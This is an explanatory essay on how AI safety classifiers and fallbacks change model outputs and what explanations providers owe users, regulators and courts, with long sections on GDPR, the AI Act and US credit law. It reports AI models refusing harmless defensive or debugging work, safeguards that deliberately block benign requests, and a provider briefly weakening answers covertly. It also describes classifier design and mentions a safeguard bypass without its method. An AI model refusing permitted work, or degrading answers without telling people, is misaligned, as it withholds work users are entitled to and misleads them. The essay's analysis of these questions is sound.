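# Explaining to users, regulators and courts why an AI safety system changed an output

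## How a safety system changes an answer, and what explaining it can mean

Commercial AI services such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT put a safety system around the language model that answers questions. This system is a set of automated checks and rules meant to keep people from using the model to build weapons, break into computers or do other serious harm. When a check is triggered, the system may refuse to answer, replace the answer with one from a weaker model, deliberately make the answer worse, or cut it off halfway. Any such step is called a safety intervention.

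Safety systems sometimes change answers for users who asked for nothing harmful. These users may want to know what happened and why, and so may a regulator that oversees the provider or a court hearing a dispute about damage from the changed answer. People disagree about what explanation the provider owes them. The question is hard because the models that do the checking are opaque, providers keep their exact settings confidential, and the same request can pass once and fail the next time.

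There are four main positions on what explanation is owed. The first, modeled on the European right to explanation, is that each affected person is owed an explanation of their own case. The second is that a short list of reasons is enough, like the one a lender sends when it refuses a loan. The third is that only regulators and courts should get the full account, in confidence. The fourth is that there is no general duty to explain. All four depend on assumptions about how the safety system works.

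### Ways of intervening

Some protections are built into the model itself. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it produces refusals of its own. Models trained this way also tend to refuse harmless requests, and Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) study why in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which draws on 2,390 real examples from a US student cyber-defense competition, reports that models refuse authorized defensive work when its wording resembles that of an attack. The model generates these refusals the same way it generates any other text, without a cutoff set by developers, so there is no separate score to look up afterwards.

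A safety classifier is a smaller model that scores requests or outputs for possible harm while the main model is in use. The provider picks a threshold, and the classifier acts on anything that scores above it. An input classifier scores the user's request. *Exstill* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's first published design, in which an output classifier scores the reply as it appears, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and halts it when the score crosses the threshold. An answer can therefore break off mid-sentence.

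Newer systems score the request and the reply together, in stages to reduce computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). The probe runs on all traffic and takes almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a second classifier that needs more compute, and the system then acts on a weighted combination of the two scores. The system also averages the probe's score over a run of tokens, so that one spike does not flag a whole conversation. As a result, there is often no trigger word to cite in an explanation.

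Google has put probes of this type into Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a design with two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as misuse, and a larger language model decides the cases in between. In this design, either the probe or the language model could have flagged a given request.

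The provider decides separately what to do after a flag. It can block the reply, hand the request to another, usually less capable, model (a fallback), or weaken the answer without telling the user. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard of this last kind for some requests about AI development, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported. Anthropic soon walked the safeguard back, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

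The provider can also act on the user's account. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, its members' common measures include ending a user's session, sending flagged content to human reviewers and reserving some capabilities for verified users. These measures affect answers to the user's future requests as well as the current one. The evidence for them can also come from checks that run after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying. The assessment includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation of what led to it. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, with 1% false positives (harmless requests that were flagged).

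### A debugging request that scores 0.62

Suppose a programmer maintains the image-upload code for a company's website, and one file makes it crash. She pastes the crash report into an AI service and asks for the cause of the memory error, and for a small test file that reliably reproduces the crash so that she can check her repair. This is ordinary debugging, but someone who wanted to attack the site would ask for something similar. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, and somewhat resemble everyday coding requests.

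The example uses the arithmetic of Cunningham and colleagues' system. Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher score means the exchange is more like the harmful examples in training. The probe gives the exchange a raw score of 0.20, which is high enough to send it to the second classifier, which gives it 0.85. The system combines the scores as 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.85, which comes to 0.49, and the standard logistic formula converts this to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is above the provider's threshold of 0.50, so the request goes to a weaker model, which returns a tidy answer that treats a symptom of the fault and misses its cause.

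The 0.62 does not mean there is a 62% chance that the programmer is an attacker. A score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against real outcomes, and even then it would describe requests like hers as a group. The sum also contains nothing she would recognize as a reason. The provider could truthfully tell her that her raw scores were 0.20 and 0.85, but that would not help her.

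To see why the threshold isn't set higher, suppose the service receives 10,000 requests of roughly this kind a day, 100 of them harmful. The figures below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 9,900) | The programmer's request (0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 80 | 99 | passes |
| 0.50 | 92 | 297 | goes to the weaker model |
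| 0.30 | 98 | 990 | goes to the weaker model |

Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 catches 12 more harmful requests and flags 198 more harmless ones. Lowering it further to 0.30 catches only 6 more harmful requests and flags another 693 harmless ones. At that point, about nine in ten flagged requests are harmless. Whether the second reduction is justified depends on how much harm those 6 requests would have caused. If one of them might have led to an attack on a hospital, a provider could reasonably accept the additional false flags.

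A provider's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose the provider's staff regard any request that scores under 0.70 as probably harmless. A threshold of 0.50 then creates a margin from 0.50 to 0.70, and a threshold of 0.30 widens it to run from 0.30 to 0.70. The programmer's request, at 0.62, is inside the margin either way.

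The programmer's request was harmless, so the intervention was a false positive, but the system did what the provider had set it to do. The 99 harmless requests that score above 0.70 are errors in a stronger sense, because the classifier rated them as more dangerous than they were and nobody planned for that. An honest explanation would have to tell the programmer which of these had happened to her. It would be wrong to tell her "our system made an error." "We block many requests that we believe to be harmless, and yours was one" would be closer to the truth, although few people will like that explanation.

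Anthropic uses safety margins in practice. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign", and that it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. Shortly after that launch, Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would more often flag harmless requests like the programmer's "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

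Retraining a classifier, like moving its threshold, can change which questions get caught, because the same question can get a different score. Fable 5 went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules from which the biology classifier learns and retrained it, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

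Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% of queries for their system, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The Fable and Cunningham rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and the Cunningham system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity and other areas. Neither is a false-positive rate, because both include correct flags.

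Another reason for caution is that a rate measured in the laboratory may not hold outside it. Engineers usually choose a threshold by running the classifier on a sample of harmless prompts and allowing, say, 5% of them to be flagged. In tests in *Beyond AUROC* (2026), thresholds chosen this way on a curated sample exceeded the 5% target on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Even a small overshoot can add many errors, as in the *ConformalGuard* (2026) example of an email filter that wrongly flags 1.5% of messages instead of 1%, or 750 a day instead of the expected 500.

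### What a user of Claude Fable is told

Anthropic documents its interventions in unusual detail, so its Fable models are a good example of what real users see. If the programmer had been using Fable 5.1 in one of Anthropic's own apps in autumn 2026, she would have seen a notice that the model had switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests, and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. The newer Fable 5.2 uses the same two models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

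The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless she switches back by hand. If she does, the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. She can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and she chooses what to do next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that on the Opus 5 and 5.5 models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright instead of triggering a fallback.

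Software developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface get more. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the technical documentation, lists five categories that can accompany a refusal by a classifier:

- "cyber", for requests that could enable harm such as the development of malware;
- "bio", for requests that could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods;
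- "frontier_llm", for help in developing competing AI models;
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer;
- "general_harms", for other areas of the company's usage policy.

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger these categories, but gives no such warning for the reasoning category. The category comes with a sentence of explanation, such as the documentation's example, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Developers also get a record of each attempt, including failed ones.

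When a refusal fits none of the five categories, both the category and the sentence are null (empty). Anthropic tells developers to treat these empty values as normal and permanent. The developer then knows that a classifier declined the request, but not why.

Even when the user is given a sentence of explanation, it can mislead her about whose words caused the block. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, web search results, files and material from connected services. A block can therefore come from text the user never typed. Suppose the programmer's crash report includes borrowed code in which a stranger left a comment describing an old break-in. If that comment pushed her score over the threshold, the sentence about cyber harm would lead her to reword her question, which would achieve nothing. She would have to delete a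 line she may never have noticed.

The stakes in any one case are usually small, but a refusal may cost money. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output in the biology, AI-development and reasoning categories, where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for cyber refusals at that stage. When a refusal arrives partway through an answer, Anthropic bills for the request and the text already produced.

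### Notice, individual explanation, system-level account

People who call for "an explanation" of a safety intervention can mean different things, and distinguishing three terms makes their disagreements easier to follow.

Notice means telling the user that an intervention took place, with or without saying why. The label "Opus 4.8" on the programmer's answer is a modest form of notice. Without it, she would take the weaker model's answer for the stronger model's best effort and have no reason to ask for anything further.

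An individual explanation explains why a particular request or person was treated a certain way. Anthropic's sentence about cyber harm is one, but it isn't very specific, since it would apply equally well to any other request in the same category. A fuller version might tell the programmer that the classifier responded mainly to her asking for a file that reliably causes a crash, and that the same question without that demand would have passed. But the way the score was produced may prevent anyone from saying this truthfully, and it may be unwise to say it to a stranger who might not be debugging anything.

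A system-level account describes how a safety system works and how often it errs, without reference to a particular case. Anthropic's August post on biology is a partial example. It explains what the classifier is for, why the company started with a very broad one, and how much fallbacks have dropped since. It omits the share of harmless questions the classifier still flags, which is the number an outsider would most want.

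Which of these is useful depends on who is asking. A user mostly wants to correct the request or contest the decision. The programmer wants to know whether to reword her question, remove the crash report or give up and do the work by hand. If she thinks the flag was wrong, she wants to tell someone who can change it. Anthropic offers a feedback button, and people in security and the life sciences can apply for looser safeguards through its verification programs. She needs a quick explanation of her own case in words she can act on, which the system's average error rate doesn't give her.

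A regulator supervises the whole system, so her case is one data point. The regulator wants to know how many harmless requests the system flags, whether it does this more often to some groups of users, whether the margin is proportionate to the danger, and whether the provider's figures hold up under independent testing. Answering these questions requires an account of the whole system and enough access to check it. Government testers already do some checking of this kind. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change, and Anthropic reports that they found both versions extremely strong. But a supervisor would ask as much about the burden on people like the programmer as about resistance to attack.

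A court gets involved after something has gone wrong and has to decide who is liable. Suppose the programmer trusted the weaker model's answer and put the faulty repair into service, and a thief later used the same flaw to steal customer records. The customers sue her employer, and the employer blames the AI provider. The court has to establish, perhaps two years later, which model answered, what caused the switch and whether the programmer saw the notice. These questions require an explanation of the individual event. The court also has to decide whether a careful provider would have set the system up that way, which requires an account of the whole system. Both the explanation and the account need to be true. A plausible story about why the classifier fired might be enough for the programmer to get back to work, but in court it could put the loss on the wrong party.

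## The view that each affected person is owed an individual explanation

If the programmer is told only that her request "could enable cyber harm", she can reply that she meant no harm, but she can't point to a mistake, because she doesn't know what the system took into account. People who believe that providers owe every affected person an individual explanation argue from cases like this that a right to contest decisions is of little use to someone who can't learn the reasons for them.

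On this view, a system-level account can't replace an individual explanation. If the provider publishes that it flags 3% of harmless requests, the programmer learns that harmless requests get caught, but she still can't show that hers was one of them. The provider also owes her an explanation on this view even if it made no error. Someone who hears the reasons may find them good and drop the complaint.

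The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the view on moral grounds in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is their need to be able to put their own case to those who hold power over them and to adjust their conduct to the rules by which others judge them. Opaque decisions make both harder. Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people cannot simply opt out of, such as the labor market and the criminal courts. An AI subscription is easier to give up, though less so for a programmer whose employer pays for one service and allows no other.

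### Whether European law contains the right

The strongest legal support for this view comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

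Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the opening paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons for a law. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued from this that lawmakers had left the right out of the binding text. They also pointed out that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" appears in Articles 13 and 14, which tell companies what to disclose when they obtain someone's data. At that stage there is usually no decision to explain, so the company can only describe its system in general. Wachter and her co-authors concluded that the same phrase in Article 15 requires only a general description too.

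Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It should tell her enough to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. On their reading, the programmer could get an account of what happened to her own request, whereas the earlier reading would give her a system-level account at most.

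### A phone contract for €10 a month

The question reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give or extend a contract that would have cost €10 a month to a customer identified only as CK, because of Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment of her creditworthiness.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had disclosed a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

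That ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
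- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (the range of ages that count alike, for instance).

The expert said the company should also supply a fifth item, a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check the other four.

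CK had good reason to want the company's account checked. The information it had given her showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the account was untrue.

Invented figures can show how the same data could produce both results, since the judgment doesn't give the real weights. Suppose the company rates each factor from 0 to 100, and the operator turns down anyone whose total is under 50.

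| Factor | Value | Points at equal weights | Points if address counts for 80% and the others for 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 90 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| Sex | 85 | 28.3 | 8.5 |
| Address | 20 | 6.7 | 16.0 |
| Total | | 65.0 | 33.5 |

CK passes comfortably with equal weights but fails with the second set. If the company used the second set and told her about the first, she would not know that she failed because of her address. With the expert's four items, she could do the sum herself. The list of other scores would help her see whether the company did the same sum for everyone.

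### SCHUFA and the question it left open

The Vienna court sent its questions to the EU Court of Justice in 2022, and the Court put them on hold until it had decided a German case, *SCHUFA Holding*. SCHUFA is a credit agency that sells scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It answered in general terms and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

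In December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise applicants could not get an explanation, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was produced and the agency, which did know, would have no duty to tell them. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling did not settle the scope of the right to meaningful information, which was the issue in CK's case.

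### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice looked first at the word "meaningful", which is worded differently across the EU's languages. The Dutch text uses a word that means "useful", the Romanian one that means "relevant" and the Spanish one that means "significant". The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

The Court then reasoned from the purpose of the right that people cannot properly state their view of a decision or contest it unless they first understand the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. Recital 71 is not binding by itself, but that didn't matter because the Court used it to interpret the article, which is binding. The Court agreed with Wachter and her co-authors that Article 15 belongs together with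 Articles 13 and 14, but it did not accept that this limits people to a general description, and so it sided with Selbst and Powles on the main point.

A company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used a person's data to reach a specific result. The word "actually" matters in CK's case because of the contradiction the Vienna court had noticed, which the Court divided into two problems. The company may never have shown CK the profile the operator relied on, in which case she can get it through her ordinary right of access to her data, which includes data a company has generated about her. But the company must also explain why the actual profiling came out differently from the result it had reported to her. With the invented figures above, it would have to tell her that her address had counted for far more than the other factors.

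Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced a result and is not merely plausible. The Court didn't use the word, but it imposed a very similar requirement. "Equal weighting" was a short, clear explanation, but it was still wrong if it did not describe the profiling that led to CK being refused.

The Court also held that a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still explain its system even if the system is too complicated to explain easily. The judges cited EU guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. The person must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. *Automated credit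 assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, adds "and how they have been used", which goes slightly beyond the wording of that passage in the judgment.

The Court suggested, as one possible answer, telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. With the invented figures, the company could tell her that an address rated 41 instead of 20 would have got her the contract. She can't do much about her address's rating without moving, but she could contest the decision by showing that the company has an old address on file, or by objecting to being judged by her neighborhood. Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed counterfactual explanations in 2018, with Chris Russell, as a way to help people without revealing the model's internal workings. The Court said only that the Vienna court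 could find such an explanation sufficient, so other forms remain possible.

The judges did not go through the expert's list item by item, but they made clear that the formula alone would not be enough. The other people's scores are harder to disclose because they are those people's personal data. A company that believes the information contains such data or trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation but may be unable to check it herself, and the company's first account had not matched the result.

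### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right to explanation, which also covers decisions in which a person takes part. The European Commission's *Article 86* puts the duty to explain on the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the AI system in its work. The company that developed the system has no duty to the affected person under this article.

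The right under Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as a system for hiring, education or credit. It does not cover Annex III systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

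Safety interventions can affect decisions that must be explained to the people concerned. Suppose an employer uses an AI service to rank job applicants, and one of them has worked with explosives in a quarry. A safety classifier flags her résumé, a weaker model ranks her near the bottom, and a manager rejects her after reading the ranking. The employer owes her an explanation of the AI system's part in the decision. It can't give a complete one unless it knows that a different model ranked her, and only the AI provider can tell it that. An individual's right to an explanation therefore depends on the notice and records providers give the businesses that build on their models.

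Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. CK's refusal came from an automated credit assessment, so she would rely on the GDPR. The quarry worker would need Article 86 because a manager made the decision, unless the manager relied so heavily on the ranking that the reasoning in *SCHUFA Holding* brought her case under the GDPR as well.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

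Lawmakers postponed much of the AI Act in 2026, but not Article 86 itself. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), delay the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, those sections will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* doesn't list it among the exceptions, so it has applied since the general date of August 2, 2026. In *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the law firm Steptoe likewise reads the amendments as leaving other obligations on their original dates.

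The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. An employer could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027, so it owes no explanation before then. The rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

The reasons for the delay somewhat support the applicant's case. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and an employer can tell an applicant what part a ranking played without either. But the employer does need information from the system's developer, whose duty to supply it was also postponed. The amended text doesn't resolve the point.

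The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package of amendments that would rewrite Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments dropped the rewrite from their first draft compromise (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

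The governments announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary for an association of privacy professionals, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides can't begin negotiating a final text until it does. Until they agree on one, the articles that the Court interpreted in CK's case remain unchanged.

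### An explanation for the programmer

A switch to a weaker model probably wouldn't count in law as a decision under Article 22, but the Court's standard is still a useful measure of what the programmer receives. The sentence about cyber harm falls well short of that standard because it leaves out what material the system read, how the system reached its result and what would have changed it.

To do better, the provider would have to investigate a little. Suppose it suspects that her request for a file that reliably causes the crash made the difference. It removes that sentence and runs both classifiers again. The probe's raw score falls from 0.20 to −0.30, and the second classifier's from 0.85 to −0.40. The weighted sum is now 0.55 × −0.30 + 0.45 × −0.40, or about −0.35, which converts to 0.41. That is below the threshold of 0.50, so the stronger model would have answered. The provider could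 then write to her:

> Our automated safety system sent your request to a weaker model, without any involvement from our staff. The system compares each exchange with examples of harmful and harmless ones, and it switches models when the resemblance to the harmful ones passes a set level. It read only your question, the crash report you pasted in and the beginning of the reply. We set the level low on purpose, so it catches many requests that are probably harmless, including yours. We are not accusing you of anything. When we ran your request again without the sentence asking for a file that reliably causes the crash, the result was low enough for the stronger model. If you think we should have let the original through, you can reply to this message and a member of our staff will look at it.

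This explanation is fairly close to what the Court described. It covers the procedure, the data and the principle behind the low setting, and it includes a counterfactual. It leaves out the scores and weights. She could also contest it, replying that a test file is a normal part of repairing a crash and that a system that flags one will hinder many people who fix software.

The letter's accuracy depends on the investigation behind it. Suppose the stranger's comment about an old break-in, which appeared in her crash report, had raised the score, and the provider had never tested for this. A letter that attributed the score to her own wording would then resemble the explanation CK received, which was clear but did not match how the result was produced. Under the Court's reasoning, the provider would have to correct the letter and tell her about the comment.

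The affected person also has to know that there is something to ask about. CK knew that the operator had turned her down, but a user doesn't know when the provider has secretly weakened an answer, as Anthropic at first did on Fable 5. Anyone who defends the individual right to an explanation therefore has to insist on notice as well.

### Burden and confusion

Companies can object that individual explanations would be expensive and of little help. A safety system processes a great many requests, and its classifiers produce scores rather than reasons. A page about probes and thresholds may leave a user more confused about why she got a worse answer.

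The Court of Justice in effect answered both complaints with the same requirement. A company with a complex system still owes a short explanation in plain language, but it doesn't have to describe all of that complexity. The letter to the programmer is under 200 words and doesn't mention a classifier or probe.

The cost depends mostly on whether a person has to write each letter. At a threshold of 0.50, the invented service flags 389 requests a day, of which 297 are harmless. At ten minutes each, writing the letters would take about 65 hours a day, or eight full-time employees. But under Article 15, people get an explanation when they ask for one. If one flagged user in ten asked, a single employee could keep up. Running the classifiers a few more times for each letter would add little to the cost. A large provider would need more staff, but it would also have more income to pay them.

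The Court's answer is less helpful for deciding what to put in the letter. A credit score like CK's depends on a limited set of fixed factors, and a company can change them one at a time and report what happens. The programmer's request is free text with a long crash report attached, and there are countless ways to change it. It might have passed without the sentence about the test file, without the stranger's comment, or with an added line saying that she maintains the code for her employer. All three statements could be true at once, and each would suggest a different reason and a different next step for her. Requiring the company to report what it "actually applied" excludes false explanations but leaves the provider to choose among several true ones, and a provider with something to hide could pick the least embarrassing.

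## The view that a short list of principal reasons is enough, as in credit

US credit law requires a lender that turns down a loan to name its principal reasons, meaning the few factors that counted most against the applicant. The lender may not leave out any of them, even an embarrassing one, but it can keep its scoring formula secret. Lenders have worked under this duty since Congress created it in 1976. People who hold the second view want AI providers to do the same, giving the user two or three specific, true reasons while keeping the scores, weights and threshold secret.

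### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The duty to give reasons for a refusal makes discrimination harder to hide, and it helps applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, described both purposes in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022).

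Those rules are called Regulation B, and the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the section on notices and its official commentary. A lender must give notice when it refuses an application, closes an account, makes an account's terms worse or declines to raise a credit limit. It normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application. It can either include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender must supply the reasons within 30 days.

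The reasons must be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. That would be true of everyone it refuses, and none of them could act on it. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help.

The reasons must also describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", which is close to the standard the EU Court of Justice set in CK's case. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to tell him so, even if he can't see what his car has to do with repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain the connection. It may also write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant then knows which factor hurt him, but not why, how much it counted, or whether his figure was too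 high or too low.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties for anyone who refuses a person something because of a consumer report, a file on that person compiled by an outside company such as a credit bureau. It covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. Under the statute (govinfo, *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports*), they must notify the person and disclose any credit score they used. They must also list up to four "key factors" that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries into the person's credit. They must also name the company that supplied the report (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

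A lender can't use the key factors in place of the reasons that ECOA requires, because they explain a credit bureau's score and the lender may have refused the loan for some other reason. It also can't just say that it consulted a credit report. If it refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, it has to tell the applicant that.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to give customers more than a list of reasons when they use AI to deny them a loan or account. Banks will have to show customers all the data the AI used and let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

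### A car loan refused at 175 points

In an invented example, a man applies for a $9,000 car loan. The lender scores applicants on four factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points. He gets 175. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons for the denial. The lender can compare his points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants.

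| Factor | His points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55 | 60 | 5 | 87 | 32 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 45 | 25 | 46 | 26 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Payment history | 70 | 48 | none | 56 | none |
| Total | 175 | 203 | | 241 | |

Compared with people who just passed, he falls well short on his time in the job and his card balances, and is nearly level on income. A lender using this method would probably list two reasons:

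> We are unable to approve your application for a car loan of $9,000. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Length of employment
> 2. Balances on your credit cards compared with their limits

The real notice would also contain a standard paragraph about discrimination and the addresses of the lender and its supervising agency. If the card balances came from a credit bureau's report, the lender would have to name the bureau too.

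His biggest shortfall compared with all applicants is in income, so a lender using that method would probably list income first of three reasons. Both notices would be lawful. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results, so lenders have some choice of method.

He would not learn from either notice that he was 25 points short. Suppose that repaying most of his card debt would raise his points for card balances from 30 to 55, which alone would get him the loan. A counterfactual explanation could include this, whereas the list of principal reasons only identifies his balances as part of the problem.

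### Complex models are no excuse

A lender can read the reasons off a table like this one by subtraction. Many lenders now use machine-learning models with far more factors, which interact in ways that even the lender may not understand. The CFPB's 2022 circular says that lenders must give specific reasons whatever technology they use, and that they may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. It also says that a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. Some lenders run software that estimates afterwards which factors mattered, but the CFPB warned that these estimates are approximations and that the lender must be able to check them.

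In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders can't just tick the closest match on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms. If a model turns someone down because of his profession, the lender probably can't write "insufficient projected income", even if it believes that people in that profession earn less. If a model cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the kind of goods. The CFPB thought that such detail matters most when a model uses data that people wouldn't expect a lender to look at.

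By this standard, the sentence about cyber harm that the programmer received is as inadequate as a lender's statement that an applicant did not meet its internal standards. The empty category that Anthropic sometimes returns to developers would be even more clearly inadequate.

### The withdrawal of the circulars

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where that reduced the burden on companies, and that it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement. It also saw no strong reason for companies to rely on the old documents, which were generally not binding. The agency added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

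Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains that the CFPB's withdrawal of its two circulars did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary. The CFPB can't drop the regulation or commentary as easily as a circular, because it adopted them after public consultation. It also did not criticize the reasoning in either circular. The main points of both were already in the regulation and commentary, which make no exception for complex models. Lenders and applicants lost the agency's view on particular cases, such as the man refused because of his profession. A court may still find that view persuasive, but the CFPB is unlikely to press it for now.

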